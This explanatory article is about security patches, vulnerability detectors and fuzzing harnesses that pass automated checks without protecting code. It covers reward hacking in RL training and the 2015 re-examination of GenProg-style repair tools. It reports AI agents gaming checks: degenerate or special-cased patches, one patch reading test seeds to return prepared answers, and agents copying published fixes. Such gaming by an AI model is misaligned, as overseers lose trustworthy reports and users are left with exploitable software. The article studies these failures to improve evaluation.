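# Security patches, detectors and fuzzing tests that pass their checks without protecting

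## What is checked in defensive security work, and what is wanted

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to reveal stored passwords or run their own code. Defensive security work means finding these flaws before attackers do and fixing them without breaking the program. Specialists used to do nearly all of this by hand, with some help from testing tools. Large language models, the AI systems that write text and code, now do a growing share of this work. They write patches (code changes that fix a vulnerability), classify code as vulnerable or not, and write the small programs that connect automated testing tools to the code being tested.

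These tasks are hard to grade because protection must hold for every input an attacker might send, and nobody can observe that directly. Developers who compare or train these systems therefore rely on a checkable surrogate, a result that a machine can verify and that stands in for protection. For example, the recorded crash no longer happens, the tests pass, the answer matches a label, or more code runs. A check is the automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an output; papers also call it an oracle, a verifier or a grader. It can pass a wrong output, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection.

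### The tools behind the checks

Much of this research concerns C and C++, which don't stop a program from writing past the end of a piece of memory. Such writes often have no visible effect, so testers add a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that stops the program when it detects an error such as an out-of-bounds write. A widely used one is *AddressSanitizer*, part of the LLVM compiler project. It keeps a map of the bytes the program may access and checks the map before each access. Microsoft's *asan shadow bytes* explains that each "shadow" byte in this map describes eight bytes of program memory. Zero means that all eight are accessible, a number *k* from one to seven means that only the first *k* are, and a negative number means that none are. When a check fails, the program prints a report and exits with a non-zero code, which another program can use as the test result.

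A sanitizer report is strong evidence of a bug, since AddressSanitizer by design raises no false alarms. A run with no report is much weaker evidence that the code is safe, because it covers only the input that was run and the kinds of error the tool detects. AddressSanitizer does not detect reads of uninitialized memory, which a separate tool, MemorySanitizer, looks for. Nor does it detect a missing permission check or a database command injected through a web form, since neither corrupts memory.

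A fuzzer runs a program on very many generated inputs to try to make it fail. LLVM's *libFuzzer* starts from a collection of sample inputs, changes them at random, and keeps a changed input whenever it reaches code that no earlier input had reached. Coverage, the share or amount of code that has run, therefore guides the search. The documentation includes a toy program that fails only on inputs beginning with "HI!". Random guessing would produce those three bytes about once in 16.7 million tries. In the example log, libFuzzer reaches new code at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and then finds the string. When a sanitizer stops the program, the fuzzer saves to disk the input that caused the failure. That file is a proof of concept, an input or script that triggers a vulnerability, and anyone can replay it later.

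Regression tests check that a change to a program has not broken what already worked. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, and the whole suite runs again after every change. How much a passing suite shows depends on what its tests compare. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test can execute a changed line without checking the behaviour that the line affects.

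### What each task should achieve

To protect a program, a patch must be a correct fix, one that closes the vulnerability on every route, keeps the intended behaviour and adds no new flaw. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, describe this requirement using invariants, which are conditions that the program should always maintain. A good patch repairs the invariant where it breaks instead of only suppressing the resulting crash.

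The usual check is less thorough. A repair system compiles the patched program, tries to reproduce the vulnerability, and runs the program's test suite (*PatchIsland*, 2026). A patch that passes is called "accepted" here and "plausible" in the repair literature. Trying to reproduce the vulnerability is often a weak test of security, because repair tools often start from a single exploit, as the survey *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes. An accepted patch may therefore leave the flaw open to other inputs. It may also be a degenerate patch, one that passes by removing, blocking or bypassing functionality instead of repairing it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term "silent failures" for patches that pass functional validation while the vulnerability remains or a new one appears.

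Even a careful replay has this limit. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that requires a proof of concept to work on the original program, stop working after the patch, and work again once the system removes the patch. The last step guards against crediting the patch when the crash vanished for an unrelated reason. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, though the AI worker transcribed the outcomes itself and the researchers did not rerun them. The researchers do not treat the result as a measure of general correctness, which they think requires project-specific tests and human review.

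A vulnerability detector protects software if it flags dangerous code because of what makes the code dangerous, including in new programs, and leaves safe code alone. The check compares the detector's answers with a dataset that labels each function as vulnerable or not, and doesn't run the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the lack of reliable execution signals for detection, which leaves annotated labels as the source of supervision. The labels don't include reasons, so a detector can match them by relying on something incidental, such as a function name that is common in vulnerable code.

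A harness is the small program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. It protects if it exercises that code as real, hostile input would, exposing genuine flaws. Its author usually checks whether it compiles, how much coverage it reaches and whether it produces crashes. LLVM's documentation recommends coverage as an "easy to use metric" for deciding whether a harness needs more work, but coverage measures only how much of the code runs. Crashes also need interpretation, because a harness that calls a library in a way its developers forbid can produce failures that no attacker could cause.

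### One overflow and five ways to stop the crash

An example from Meta shows how far apart the check and the aim can lie. The company's article introduces AutoPatchBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for AI repair of vulnerabilities that fuzzing has found, and it opens with this C function:

```c
void process_input(const char *input) {
    char buffer[8];
    strcpy(buffer, input);
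    printf("Processed: %s\n", buffer);
}
```

The function `strcpy` copies characters until it meets the zero byte that ends a C string. The buffer has room for seven characters and that zero. A longer string overwrites neighbouring memory, which may let an attacker change data that controls what the program does next. In Meta's example, a fuzzer supplies a long run of the letter A and the program crashes. Each change below stops that crash.

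| Change to the function | What happens on other inputs | What would expose a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any string of eight or more characters, then copy as before | Short strings print as before; long ones produce an error | Nothing, if refusal is what the callers expect |
| Delete the copy and start with an empty buffer | Every input prints as an empty string | A test that compares the printed text |
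| Return at once if the input equals the recorded one | Any other long string still overflows | A second crashing input, or a short fuzzing run |
| Enlarge the buffer to 8,192 bytes | Strings of 8,192 characters or more overflow | Fuzzing with inputs that long |
| Copy at most seven characters | Long strings lose everything after the seventh character | A test with a long string and an agreed result |

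Deleting the copy is a clear example of a degenerate patch, because it removes the function's purpose along with the dangerous operation. A cruder version would delete the line and leave the buffer unfilled, so the program would print whatever bytes were already there, possibly left over from earlier work. If one of those eight bytes is zero, the read stays within bounds and AddressSanitizer reports no error. The patch then passes crash replay, even though it has replaced an overflow with a possible leak.

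A patch that returns early on the recorded input is special-casing, which means writing code that detects a test's inputs or surroundings and returns the result needed to pass. The patch protects against only that input, but it passes both crash replay and the existing tests because the replay uses exactly that input and no ordinary test would.

A fuzzer can also miss the overflow in the enlarged buffer. When libFuzzer starts without sample inputs or a length setting, as in its documentation's toy example, it generates inputs of at most 4,096 bytes. If a harness passes these to the function as strings, they won't overflow an 8,192-byte buffer, however long the fuzzer runs. An attacker can still overflow it by sending a string longer than the buffer.

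The bounded copy at the bottom of the table is Meta's own suggested repair, alongside a length check. It prevents the out-of-bounds write, but it also silently shortens long input. "configuration" becomes "configu", and "account10" and "account12" both become "account". This hardly matters in a function that only prints a line, but if the same string were later used to select a user's record, the repair would mix up two customers. *CodeMechanic* (2026), which reports a manual audit of accepted patches, has a category that seems to fit such cases, "Correct Boundary with Silent Error". A sensible fix from an experienced team can change what a program does, and whether the change is acceptable depends on a specification that the code does not contain.

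The same ambiguity can cause a false rejection. Suppose an evaluator uses the bounded copy as the reference and compares every other patch with it on long inputs. The length check would fail because it refuses a string that the reference shortens, although many engineers would prefer the length check. Meta's benchmark uses a comparison of this general kind, along with ten more minutes of fuzzing. Both are held-out checks, which the system could not see or run while it produced its patch, and they rejected most of the patches that had stopped the crash.

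A detector or fuzzing harness can also pass its check on the same four lines without protecting against the overflow. A detector that flags every function containing `strcpy` would match the label on the original. But it would also flag the safe version, which adds a length check and still calls `strcpy`, and it would miss the same overflow written as a loop. A harness that always calls the function with the word "hello" gets full coverage because it runs every line, but it can never trigger the overflow.

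### How a check becomes a reward

Developers can use a check to train a model as well as to grade finished work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a task, an automatic check gives each attempt a reward of one or zero, and the training procedure makes the choices in attempts that pass more likely. Meta suggests this use for the tooling around its patch generator.

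*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives the arithmetic for a common method. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the basic learning signal for attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's average, *A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*. Suppose 4 of 16 patches pass. The average is 0.25, so each passing patch receives +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If one of the four passes because it deletes the vulnerable function, it receives the same +0.75 as a correct fix, and the model becomes more likely to delete functions. (Xiaomi's full procedure adds quality rankings for coding tasks, partly to separate one passing patch from another.)

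Xiaomi's team also trained a model on a security task checked by a sanitizer. The model had to reproduce known vulnerabilities by constructing inputs that trigger particular bugs, which is closer to an attacker's skill than to patching. Large C and C++ projects contain dozens of reachable crashes, so a crash alone was not enough to earn the reward. The check accepts an input only if the type of error and the function where it occurred both match the original sanitizer report. The team rejected two alternatives. Language-model judges gave different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. Testing whether an input crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one fails when the repair is incomplete, since a correct input may crash both. Like false acceptances, false rejections harm training, because the model learns to avoid something that was right.

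Rewards for repairing code can be computed without running it. Masud and colleagues describe systems that score a security patch by how closely its text matches the developer's patch. For the eight-byte buffer, such a score could rank a near copy of Meta's fix, with the limit off by one, above a correct length check that is written differently.

### Error, selection and deliberate cheating

A patch that passes its check but leaves the program exposed can come about in different ways, and the finished code often does not show which.

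The difficulty of the task is enough to explain honest errors. A model, like a human programmer, can try to fix the flaw but misjudge the boundary or overlook another route to the same memory, and the check is too weak to detect the mistake.

Selecting for wrong patches that pass the check doesn't require intent either. Suppose a model cannot fix a certain vulnerability, and one in fifty of its wrong patches passes the check by chance. If the system tries up to fifty times and stops at the first pass, the chance of accepting a wrong patch rises from 2% for a single attempt to about 64%, though the model is no worse. Meta's patch generator retries in this way. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that resampling cannot reduce the probability of a false positive from an imperfect verifier, so more computing power does not solve the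 problem.

Training selects in the same way, across many tasks at once. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined a public set of coding-agent transcripts whose creators had kept only those with patches that passed the tests. Of 873 patches that Rajan ran against the reference fix, a reviewing model judged 60, or 6.9%, to be wrong repairs. Other model reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no human labelled the cases. Developers had used the transcripts, including the wrong repairs, to train another model. Most of the tasks involved ordinary software bugs, but wrong security patches could enter training data in the same way.

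Deliberate cheating means that the model recognises that its output does not do the task as asked and submits it anyway. Evidence of this has to come from something other than a failed test. Researchers sometimes find it in the code, but more often they look for it in the agent's written reasoning. One patch in Rajan's sample identifies the test's random seeds and returns answers from a prepared table, which is hard to explain as a mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, outside security, and collected 681 runs that two automated judges both labelled as reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way its designer did not intend. In 404 of them (59.3%), the agent had named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. The rest contained no such plain acknowledgement.

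Inferences about a model's intent remain uncertain. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of models playing text games with planted loopholes, treats reasoning traces and repeated use of the same loophole as signs of purpose, but acknowledges that an agent may open a forbidden file out of curiosity. The word "cheating" adds to the confusion. Meta uses it for patches that stop the crash superficially, for instance by removing code, so it describes what the patch does rather than the model's intent. Meta observed more of these patches when it asked a model to retry within the same conversation. The model may have knowingly given up on the real repair, or it may have kept trying edits until something passed.

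An agent can also produce a good patch by cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* describes agents that had to repair a bug and instead downloaded a newer release of the same software to copy the published fix. The model is then rewarded for a skill it did not use.

Most studies of security patches measure error and selection together. They take outputs that passed one check, apply a stricter one, and count how many fail, without examining how the model produced them. They therefore do not distinguish wrong patches produced by cheating from other failures, and they miss cheating that produces a correct patch.

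## The theoretical case: why passing a check and protecting come apart

### Some inputs and all inputs

Protection must hold for every input, so a single failure disproves it. Passing tests prove it only if they cover every possible input, which they almost never do. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ strings of 16 non-zero bytes, and a fuzzer running a million of them a second would test about 3 × 10¹³ in a year.

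Fuzzers and human testers narrow the search by treating inputs that run the same code as alike. That assumption often fails for vulnerabilities. In Meta's eight-byte example, seven-character and eight-character strings run the same lines, but only the longer one overflows the buffer.

A check is sound if it accepts only programs that have the desired property, and complete if it accepts every program that has it. Wang and colleagues describe replay checks, such as rerunning an exploit or a test suite, as complete but not sound. Calling them complete is a slight overstatement, since tests can also reject correct programs. Adding tests helps soundness but risks making the check less complete. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, requiring more tests to pass can only shrink the accepted set or leave it unchanged. Whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends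 on whether the new tests are correct.

Analysing the code instead of running it does not remove the difficulty. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No tool can always tell whether a program can overflow a buffer. For any program *P*, a programmer could write a new program that runs *P* inside a memory-safe interpreter and then overflows a buffer if *P* finishes. The new program overflows exactly when *P* finishes, so a tool that could always detect overflows would also reveal whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

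For the same reason, no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. For any program *P*, we can write one program that returns 0 for every number *n*, and another that runs *P* for *n* steps and returns 1 if *P* has finished by then and 0 otherwise. The two agree on every *n* exactly when *P* never finishes, so a general method for deciding equivalence would also decide whether *P* finishes. This matters for patches because a claim that a patch preserves all intended behaviour is partly a claim of equivalence.

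The theorem rules out only a tool that handles every program, always answers and is always right, so useful tools can still exist if they reject some safe programs or sometimes report "don't know". The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so exhaustive checking is possible in principle, but one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many to check one by one.

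Exact checking works well when the property is narrow and the code is simple. For example, in the repair that copies at most seven characters and then adds the closing zero, the position counter starts at 0 and never passes 7, so every write stays inside the eight-byte buffer. This argument covers every possible input string, which is more than any fuzzer could test. Automated tools can construct similar proofs for larger programs, and can decide whether two short, loop-free pieces of code on fixed-size integers are equivalent. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat proof checkers as verifiers that never accept a wrong solution.

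A proof guarantees only the property it proves. The patch that deletes the copy also never writes out of bounds, so it could be proved memory-safe. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, makes the same point about the proof checker Lean. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. The survey cites an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five formal-proof benchmarks, including vacuous statements and others that nobody could prove.

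### How much an acceptance tells

If a check lets some wrong patches through, the value of a pass depends on the candidates as well as the check. Let *q* be the share of candidate patches that are correct, *a* the chance that the check accepts a correct one, and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted patches that are correct is then

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

Suppose 10% of candidate patches are correct, and the check accepts all of these and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 10 correct patches and 45 wrong ones, so only 18% of accepted patches are correct. If the check accepts just 5% of wrong patches, the number of wrong patches accepted falls to 4.5, and the share of accepted patches that are correct rises to 69%.

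In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves a general formula for how retries affect this share. If attempts at one task are independent and each passes with probability *s* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, at least one of *N* attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ. The probability that a submitted patch is correct remains *qa*/*s*. The table applies this to 100 vulnerabilities.

| Chance of accepting a wrong patch | Attempts allowed | Patches accepted | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
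|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 55 | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 0.5 | up to 5 | 98 | 18 | 80 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 14.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 0.05 | up to 5 | 54 | 37 | 17 | 69% |

With the weak check, allowing five attempts instead of one raises the number of accepted patches from 55 to 98. Correct patches increase by 8 and wrong ones by 35. The stricter check with five attempts accepts about as many patches as the weak check with one, but more than three times as many of them are correct.

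Most studies report the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which is 82% for the weak check here and 31% for the strict one. This share differs from *b* and depends on the quality of both the check and the model. The same check looks worse when a weaker model writes the patches or the vulnerabilities are harder.

Retries are also worse than the table suggests when vulnerabilities differ in difficulty. Suppose half are easy, with *q* = 0.5, and half are hard, with *q* = 0.01, and the check accepts every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones. After one attempt, 87% of accepted patches are correct. If the system may try up to 20 times, the share falls to 63%, because the additional acceptances come mostly from hard cases. Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect on programming exercises, where problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder and therefore more prone to false acceptance.

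They also accounted for the harm done by wrong answers. If a wrong patch does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting patches does more good than harm on average only while *c* is below *qa*/((1 − *q*)*b*). That limit is 0.22 for the weak check above and 2.2 for the strict one. In their experiments the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when they treated computing as free, and for some weak models it was zero. They expect errors to be especially harmful in security-sensitive work, where a bug may be exploitable.

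An additional check helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the existing checks. Replaying the same exploit adds nothing. Adding more language-model judges may add little, because they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges. Majority voting can even make errors more likely. If 60% of judges would accept a certain kind of wrong patch, a single judge chosen at random accepts it 60% of the time, but the majority of a large panel accepts it almost always.

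### What training adds

Using a check to choose among finished patches doesn't change the model, but training on the check changes how often the model writes each kind of patch. A small example shows how this training can teach a model to stop writing correct fixes even if the check accepts all of them.

Suppose a model has three strategies for one vulnerability. It writes a correct fix with probability 0.05, a degenerate patch with probability 0.15, and a patch that fails the check with probability 0.80. The first two earn a reward of 1, and the last earns 0. In a softmax policy, each strategy *i* has a score *z*ᵢ and a probability *π*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). The average reward *V* is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20.

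The plain policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward. For a softmax this effect is

∂*V*/∂*z*ᵢ = *π*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *V*),

where *R*ᵢ is the strategy's reward. The factor *π*ᵢ is there because the model gets feedback on a strategy only when it tries it. The degenerate patch's score therefore rises at a rate of 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and the correct fix's at 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so it grows at a rate of

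(0.15 − 0.05)(1 − 0.20) = 0.08,

multiplied by the learning rate. The degenerate patch was three times as common at the start, and it pulls further ahead although the two earn the same reward.

The equations also describe how training proceeds later. The sum of the three scores stays constant, and so does the difference in *e* to the power −*z* between the correct fix and the degenerate patch. Solving for successive pass rates gives these values.

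| Pass rate | Degenerate patch | Correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 41.5% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 89.9% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 96.5% | 2.5% |

The correct fix becomes more likely at first, while both strategies that pass the check are gaining probability and failure is losing it. Later the correct fix becomes less likely, and in the limit its probability falls to zero. Someone watching only the pass rate would see steady improvement throughout.

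The example assumes a single task, a separate score for each strategy, very small steps along the exact average gradient, and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Real models share parameters across tasks, so training on one task could make a model more likely to delete code, or to check bounds, on others. They also learn from small samples. With 16 attempts per task, as in Xiaomi's method, 44% of groups would contain no correct fix at the start of training, and only 7% would contain no degenerate patch.

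The outcome also depends on the form of the update. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, like Xiaomi's method, compares attempts within a group. It finds that, among correct strategies, the one that is most common at the start eventually takes over. The equations contain only the rewards, so the result should extend to a degenerate patch that the check always accepts. The paper also describes an update that multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Under this update, two strategies with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so in the example the correct fix would approach 25% instead of vanishing.

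Their main result is more reassuring, but it applies to checks whose errors are random. If *a* − *b* is positive, training drives the share of wrong answers towards zero, and errors in the check only slow the decline. If *a* − *b* is negative, wrong answers take over. At the start of the three-strategy example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so *a* − *b* is well above zero. But the check's errors are not random, since it accepts one kind of wrong patch every time. As the model shifts towards that kind, *b* climbs to 0.99 even though the check stays the same.

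Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this distinction by planting errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models opened with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off below normal. When the accepted word was "python", they wrote code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewarded phrases did the most damage when they were already frequent before training and tended to accompany wrong answers. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers usually faded. According to Gupta and Joshi, there is no general theory yet of such exploitable errors under GRPO.

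### Goodhart's law and hackable rewards

The wider principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants (*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, 2026).

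All four variants have counterparts in security work. Selecting patches by a noisy check also selects some ineffective ones that pass by luck (regressional), which is the case the acceptance formula covers. A check that works on ordinary patches may stop working on the unusual ones that hard optimisation produces (extremal). Thorough testing tends to produce high coverage, but a harness can also raise coverage by running every line on harmless input, which doesn't test the code thoroughly (causal). Special-casing exploits the check itself (adversarial).

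Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A true reward and a proxy, the measurable reward used in its place, form a hackable pair if some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For example, one model might write correct fixes 40% of the time and fail the check otherwise, while another writes correct fixes 30% of the time and patches that pass without fixing the flaw 60% of the time. Switching from the first model to the second raises the pass rate (the proxy) from 40% to 90% but lowers the rate of correct fixes (the true reward) from 40% to 30%.

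They proved that, if a model may mix its behaviours in any proportions, avoiding hackability requires a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or a reward that is constant and so teaches nothing. This result depends on allowing mixtures. If the model had to choose one of the three strategies and always use it, a worse strategy would never have a higher pass rate than a better one, though the correct fix and the degenerate patch would have the same pass rate. Even that would no longer hold if a degenerate patch were worse than an open failure, as it may be when a team closes the bug report and stops looking.

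This definition requires only that optimisation could go wrong, which is much weaker than requiring that it will. Skalse and colleagues cite an experimental study that built proxy rewards by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward for the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

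By that standard, whether the three-strategy example counts as reward hacking depends on the update rule. Passing the check and being correct have a correlation of about 0.46 at the start, so the check is a reasonable proxy. Under the plain gradient, the share of correct fixes eventually falls below its initial 5%, which counts as reward hacking. The multiplicative update raises that share towards 25%, so it doesn't meet the definition, even though three quarters of the patches are then degenerate. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalizing departures from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, but the penalty must be stronger when the correlation is weaker.

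### When an imperfect check still teaches

The main counterargument follows from the same equations. With the starting probabilities swapped, to 0.15 for the correct fix and 0.05 for the degenerate patch, the correct fix reaches 96.5% by the time the pass rate is 99%. Training against the same check then produces the right behaviour, because a correct fix was already the model's most likely way to pass.

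For small bugs, a patch that passes the tests may often be the correct fix. Rajan asked a model to write wrong patches that would pass the tests, without showing it the developer's fix. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 matched the developer's fix. Rajan concludes that when a fix is small, it is also the shortest patch that passes the tests.

Training also tolerates a good deal of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python exercises and, with a fixed probability, reversed the test results for all attempts in a group. At rates of up to 20%, average performance stayed within one percentage point of training with correct results, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Reversing a group's results reverses its learning signal, so an error rate of *p* multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2*p*, which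 at these rates weakens it but keeps its direction. However, the errors were redrawn each time the model encountered an exercise, and Plesner and colleagues note that they do not represent a check with persistent blind spots.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied blind spots that real tests already had. Zhang trained one group of models on Python exercises with the original tests, about three per exercise, and another on the same exercises with about 105 different tests each. On held-out tasks, the stricter tests gave an advantage of only 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Yet the original tests had rewarded many wrong programs. In the main model, nearly half of the programs that the original tests rewarded but the stricter tests rejected had real bugs. The untrained model already made the same kinds of error, and their share did not grow during training.

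That is evidence against the runaway growth in the three-strategy example, at least for small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) over 400 training steps. On short exercises, writing a correct program may often be the easiest way to pass. But for a vulnerability in a large C program, passing without a correct fix can be easier, since returning early on a bad input may take one line while the correct fix requires changes in several files.

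## Re-examined results from program repair before language models

Researchers met this problem long before language models could write patches. From about 2009, they built tools that tried many edits to a buggy program and kept any edit that passed the test suite. The published results looked impressive until two studies re-examined the tools in 2015. Qi, Long and colleagues retested the published patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Smith, Barr and colleagues ran the tools on small programs that had a second, independent set of tests (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*).

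### How GenProg, RSRepair and AE found patches

GenProg, the best known of these tools, uses genetic programming, a random search modelled on evolution. It needs a program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. It picks statements that run during the failing test and deletes or replaces them, or inserts other statements beside them. It takes all new code from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another. GenProg scores each candidate patch by the tests it passes, combines and changes the better ones, and stops when one passes every test.

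RSRepair tries single random edits instead of using evolutionary search, and it abandons each candidate patch at its first failed test. AE is deterministic and tries to save time by recognising equivalent candidates.

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from eight large C programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. Later papers reported that AE had fixed 54 of the same 105 bugs and that RSRepair had fixed all 24 in a smaller selection. The claims extended to security. The GenProg project page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, lists buffer overflows, integer overflows and format string vulnerabilities among the repaired defects.

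### Patches that failed their own tests

Qi and colleagues applied the published patches, ran the original test suites and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one test they had supposedly passed.

The evaluation scripts were at fault. Of the 78 libtiff scripts, 73 checked only that the program exited with code 0, the usual signal for success. A patched tool could therefore write a ruined image and still pass, and the scripts wrongly accepted 137 of the 155 libtiff patches.

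The PHP setup was worse because the script that ran the tests was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the interpreter it had just patched. If a patch broke the interpreter badly enough to crash the script, GenProg recorded a pass, because it discarded the part of the status code that indicates a crash. In the slides for their conference talk, Qi and colleagues show an accepted PHP patch that amounts to `main(){ exit(0); }`, a program that only reports success. Of the 28 PHP defects in GenProg's reported total, only 5 had a patch that actually passed the tests.

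### What the remaining patches did

Qi and colleagues then read each patch that passed and judged whether it repaired the defect. The table includes Kali, a tool they built for comparison.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a patch that really passes | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
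| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the accepted patches were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting a single early return or exit. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. The deletions were hard to spot because the edits often looked complicated, and AE's equivalence analysis was too shallow to recognise them.

Typically, the patch removed a feature that only the test that exposed the bug exercised, so no other test in the suite failed. One patched version of the compression program gzip could no longer decompress ordinary files.

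Some deletions opened security holes. One libtiff bug was a faulty integer overflow check that rejected valid input. The test suite had a test for the wrong rejection but no test that would fail without the check, so the generated patches removed the check. This brought back an earlier version's vulnerability, which could let a remote attacker run code. In the compiler fbc, the patches also removed an overly strict check that had been preventing a buffer overflow.

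These verdicts come from a rival group that was developing its own repair tools, but they are unusually easy to check because Qi and colleagues supplied a test that exposes the fault in each patch they called wrong. They also thank Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, for comments on a draft. They found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality rather than bugs, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how many real bugs such tools could fix.

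### Stricter tests left GenProg with almost nothing

To improve the check, Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced a wrong patch. The new runs produced 13 patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, the runs produced no patches. GenProg's count therefore fell from 55 defects to the 2 it had already patched correctly.

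In the acceptance formula, the stricter tests cut the chance of accepting a wrong patch but could not raise the share of candidates that were correct, which was close to zero. Many correct fixes need code that doesn't exist anywhere in the program. SPR, a later tool from the same group as Kali, could in principle express a correct patch for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could express only 3 of those. The search also had little guidance because most defects had a single failing test, so a candidate could improve on the unpatched program only by passing every test.

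Even so, the re-run was an improvement for the tool's users, because a report that no patch exists is safer than a wrong patch that passes its checks.

### Kali as a control

Kali can only remove functionality. It makes an `if` condition always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement, and it tries these edits on the 500 statements most likely to be involved in the bug. This gives fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect, compared with what appear to be tens of thousands for the earlier tools. Kali still matched or beat all of them, with patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3.

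Kali is therefore useful as a baseline, like a placebo in a drug trial. It can't write a missing bounds check or correct a calculation, so its pass rate measures how often simply removing code is enough to pass. If a sophisticated tool passes no more often than Kali, its passes are no evidence that it can repair anything.

The comparison with GenProg and AE is slightly unfair, because both tools stop at their first accepted patch and the faulty scripts may have ended some searches too early. Still, neither tool produced more correct patches than Kali. Prophet, a later tool from the same group, clearly beat Kali. It learned from past human fixes which patches to try first, and it found correct patches for 14 defects.

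Extra information helped with vulnerabilities too. ClearView, an earlier system that Qi and colleagues reviewed, observes normal runs of a program, learns conditions that hold in them, and enforces them when an attack violates one. A red team tested it on ten vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Its patches blocked attacks on nine, and at least four of those nine were fixed correctly. The patched browser also handled 57 harmless web pages outside the runs ClearView had learned from.

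### Independent tests and novice programmers

Qi and colleagues had to judge patches by hand. Smith and colleagues avoided this by using 998 buggy versions of six homework programs from an introductory C course. The programs were short enough to test thoroughly, and each had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and the researchers produced the other mainly with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program to generate inputs covering all its branches. A repair tool could use one suite, and the researchers 
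checked its patches with the other, which the tool had not seen.

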